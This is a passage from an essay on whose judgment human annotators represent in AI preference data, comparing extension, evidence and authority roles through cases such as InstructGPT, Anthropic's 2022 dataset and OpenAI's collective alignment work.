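| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Fair only if the answer is known independently | Fair, unless they share a mistake | Usually majority |
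| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or good predictors | Do you find this offensive? Would most people? | Unfair | Unfair for a sample | Record the shares |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to say this? | Unfair | Unfair | Whatever rule is fair, often majority |

### InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 data

InstructGPT mostly belongs in the first row. Its researchers wrote, in a passage that Coyne quotes, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to OpenAI's. They screened candidate annotators for agreement with their own labels, which fits that aim. But they didn't claim that researchers, annotators or customers were the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to align a model with everyone's preferences at once.

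The screening also asked candidates which cultural groups they knew well enough to recognize sensitive speech about. Coyne considers this a minor inconsistency, because it treats annotators as a source of evidence about other people. That seems harsh, since he allows that designers' own preferences can refer to someone else's, such as wanting a model to avoid whatever a community finds offensive. The InstructGPT researchers wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, so hiring people with that knowledge may have been a good way for them to extend their own judgment.

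Coyne classifies Anthropic's 2022 project under evidence, because its researchers mostly left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" to annotators and didn't select them for agreement. But it isn't clear what the labels were evidence of. The roughly 20 people who produced most of them were too few and too similar to represent the public, and the researchers had chosen them for their writing, not for any knowledge of what causes harm. Coyne thinks the Slack discussions of hard cases and the worked examples in the instructions also diluted the annotators' judgment with the researchers' own.

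The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and annotators is a poor result if the annotators were supposed to extend the researchers' judgment. If they were supplying evidence instead, they may have been right in some of the disagreements.

Clear examples of authority are rare. One that Coyne gives is jury learning, a 2022 method that models every annotator in a dataset so that a developer can choose which people or groups decide a label, and in what proportions. This makes the choice of whose views count explicit, but the developer still makes that choice and could pick a jury that is likely to give the label it wants.

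### Recruiting a diverse pool and then screening out the disagreement

Coyne argues that some roles can't be combined. For example, a panel can't have independent authority if the developer selects its members for agreeing with the researchers. But evidence and authority can be combined, as they are in a jury, whose verdict people accept both because it is likely to be right and because the jurors were chosen at random.

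Suppose a developer recruits annotators to represent the public, and 30% of them belong to a minority group. The developer then gives everyone 20 test comparisons and keeps those who match the researchers on at least 15. If majority annotators match the researchers 80% of the time on average and minority annotators 65%, about 80% of the majority will pass but only about 25% of the minority. The minority's share of the pool falls from 30% to about 12%.

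Now suppose 20% of the majority and 80% of the minority find a certain joke offensive. The overall share who find it offensive would be 38% in the original pool but only 27% in the screened pool. The real error could be larger, because within each group the test is also more likely to pass people who think like the researchers. Averaging can also hide minority views, even without screening. A developer that recruits a diverse pool to learn about different kinds of harm loses most of that information if it keeps only the majority verdict.

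If instructions are vague, one annotator may apply company policy and another community standards, so a single dataset can mix the roles. Coyne suggests that this partly explains low agreement between annotators. It may, but he does not test the idea, and researchers who read through disagreements found that many were about length and formatting.

A developer can also misdescribe the annotators' role in public. If a company selects and corrects annotators to match its own views but presents their labels as the public's view, it may appear less responsible for the resulting harm than it is. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", in which an organization uses a technical process to distance itself from its own decisions.

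### Objections to each role

Extension puts a few employees in charge of how a widely used assistant treats contested questions. Chalkidis found that documentation for leading models often didn't make clear who had chosen the aims, and that developers made these choices on behalf of their companies with little or no reflection. The best reply is that extension keeps responsibility with the company, which can't blame annotators for a bad policy if it told them to apply it. The company also has a legitimate interest in how its product responds, though this is a better reason to let the company choose the assistant's tone than to let it decide how the assistant treats abortion.

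The evidence role depends on annotators knowing something the researchers don't. Many annotators have no special knowledge of medicine or law, and even careful people accept persuasive errors. It is less obvious who the experts on harm are. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position often understand things about it that outsiders miss. A wheelchair user, for example, may notice that some travel advice would leave them stranded. This is a reason to recruit a wide range of people, even if their proportions don't match the population's.

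It is also a reason not to settle such questions by majority vote, which Coyne thinks is usually enough for facts. If one annotator in ten sees the danger, the other nine will outvote the only person with the relevant evidence. A developer would do better to ask that annotator for a reason and check it.

Current practice gives the least support to the claim that annotators' judgments carry authority. Even if InstructGPT's 40 or so annotators had been a random sample of the public, an evenly divided question would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. A sample of 1,000 would reduce that to about three points, but sample size is easier to fix than the annotators' lack of a mandate. Nobody voted for them, and the company that pays them also writes the questions and decides how to combine the answers. Coyne replies that institutions can hand over power to bodies they create, as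 governments do with independent agencies. The comparison holds only if the company doesn't interfere once the panel has decided.

### A different role for each quality

Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate qualities and choosing the annotators' role for each. The choice depends mainly on what makes an answer right. Some standards hold regardless of what anyone believes, and others consist of what a community thinks. Where neither kind of standard settles the matter and reasonable people keep disagreeing, he would choose the role of extension or authority.

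| Quality | Coyne's example | Recommended role |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence about customers |
| Factual accuracy | Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about facts |
| Offensiveness | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about opinion |
| Political controversy | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse? | Authority |

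The researchers would therefore need a representative sample of the public, rather than ten annotators, to judge the line from the rap song. If 30% of the public also found the quotation offensive, the researchers would still have to decide whether that is enough to justify the asterisks.

In the election example, who won is also a question of factual accuracy. A representative panel could vote for refusal, and the assistant would then withhold a fact it could state correctly. Coyne acknowledges that there is a fact of the matter but thinks refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A developer following his advice would still need a rule for which role takes precedence when two apply to the same response.

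Someone also has to set the weights for combining the separate labels. Coyne suggests asking whether the company, the evidence or the public should determine them. That is reasonable, but if the company sets them, it could consult a panel on political questions and then give the panel's verdict almost no weight. Using separate labels also requires different annotators and instructions for each quality, and annotators' overall impression of a response can still influence their judgment of a single quality. Coyne cites research in which labels for separate qualities did better than overall ones, but that alone doesn't show that each quality needs its own role.

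### Letting the public shape the guideline

Members of the public can also influence the guideline itself, instead of judging responses under one that someone else wrote. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Coyne discusses, an outside group chosen to be representative picks the principles, and a language model applies them, extending the group's judgment rather than the developer's.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more limited form of public input. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. They explained their rankings but didn't review the Model Spec. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of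 pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it looks. The ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, and OpenAI thinks this probably affected how it interpreted the text. Its rankings may have matched people's partly because it had learned what people like. The average also includes both prompts on which nearly everyone agreed and contested prompts, for which public input is most needed.

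Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, gives some of the results. OpenAI clarified that the model may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic or politician. Many participants wanted the model to tailor such content to particular people or groups, but OpenAI declined to allow this because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. It postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults, which many participants supported, until it had worked out safeguards.

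OpenAI had reasons to overrule participants on targeting. The participants judged individual responses, and OpenAI didn't ask them to consider what would happen if a campaign generated a million tailored messages. But a developer that weighs the public's answers against its own concerns is treating those answers as evidence. The sample also represented world opinion imperfectly, since everyone had to read English and about a third lived in the US, which has roughly 4% of the world's population. OpenAI acknowledges these limits and adds that it never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

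A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published the criteria that the same participants had rated or written for each prompt. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny (men having several wives) in rural Senegal, one positively rated criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and for this prompt it dropped both of these. The researchers warn that the shorter version often reflects the biases of the participants' dominant perspectives.

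The shorter version is easier to use as a guideline, but the full one is better evidence of how opinion divides. In a test on new responses, scores from either version matched an individual's preference a little over 60% of the time and the order of the crowd's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs. So criteria from a crowd can predict its overall verdict fairly well but still be a poor guide to what any one member wants.

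Larger and more representative samples are becoming available. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) bases preference data on a nationally representative survey of values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies representative samples from five countries, 15,000 people in all. These samples are better sources on public opinion than 1,000 English readers, but being in one doesn't give people a say over what a company does with their answers.

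OpenAI staff still make that decision. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and a broad group across the company approves the final text. Public feedback has led to many changes, but only when the company accepted it. To give the public authority in Coyne's sense, OpenAI would have to name some questions in advance, put them to a representative panel, and commit to adopting the panel's answers. The company could start with political content and keep control of the rules against catastrophic harm.
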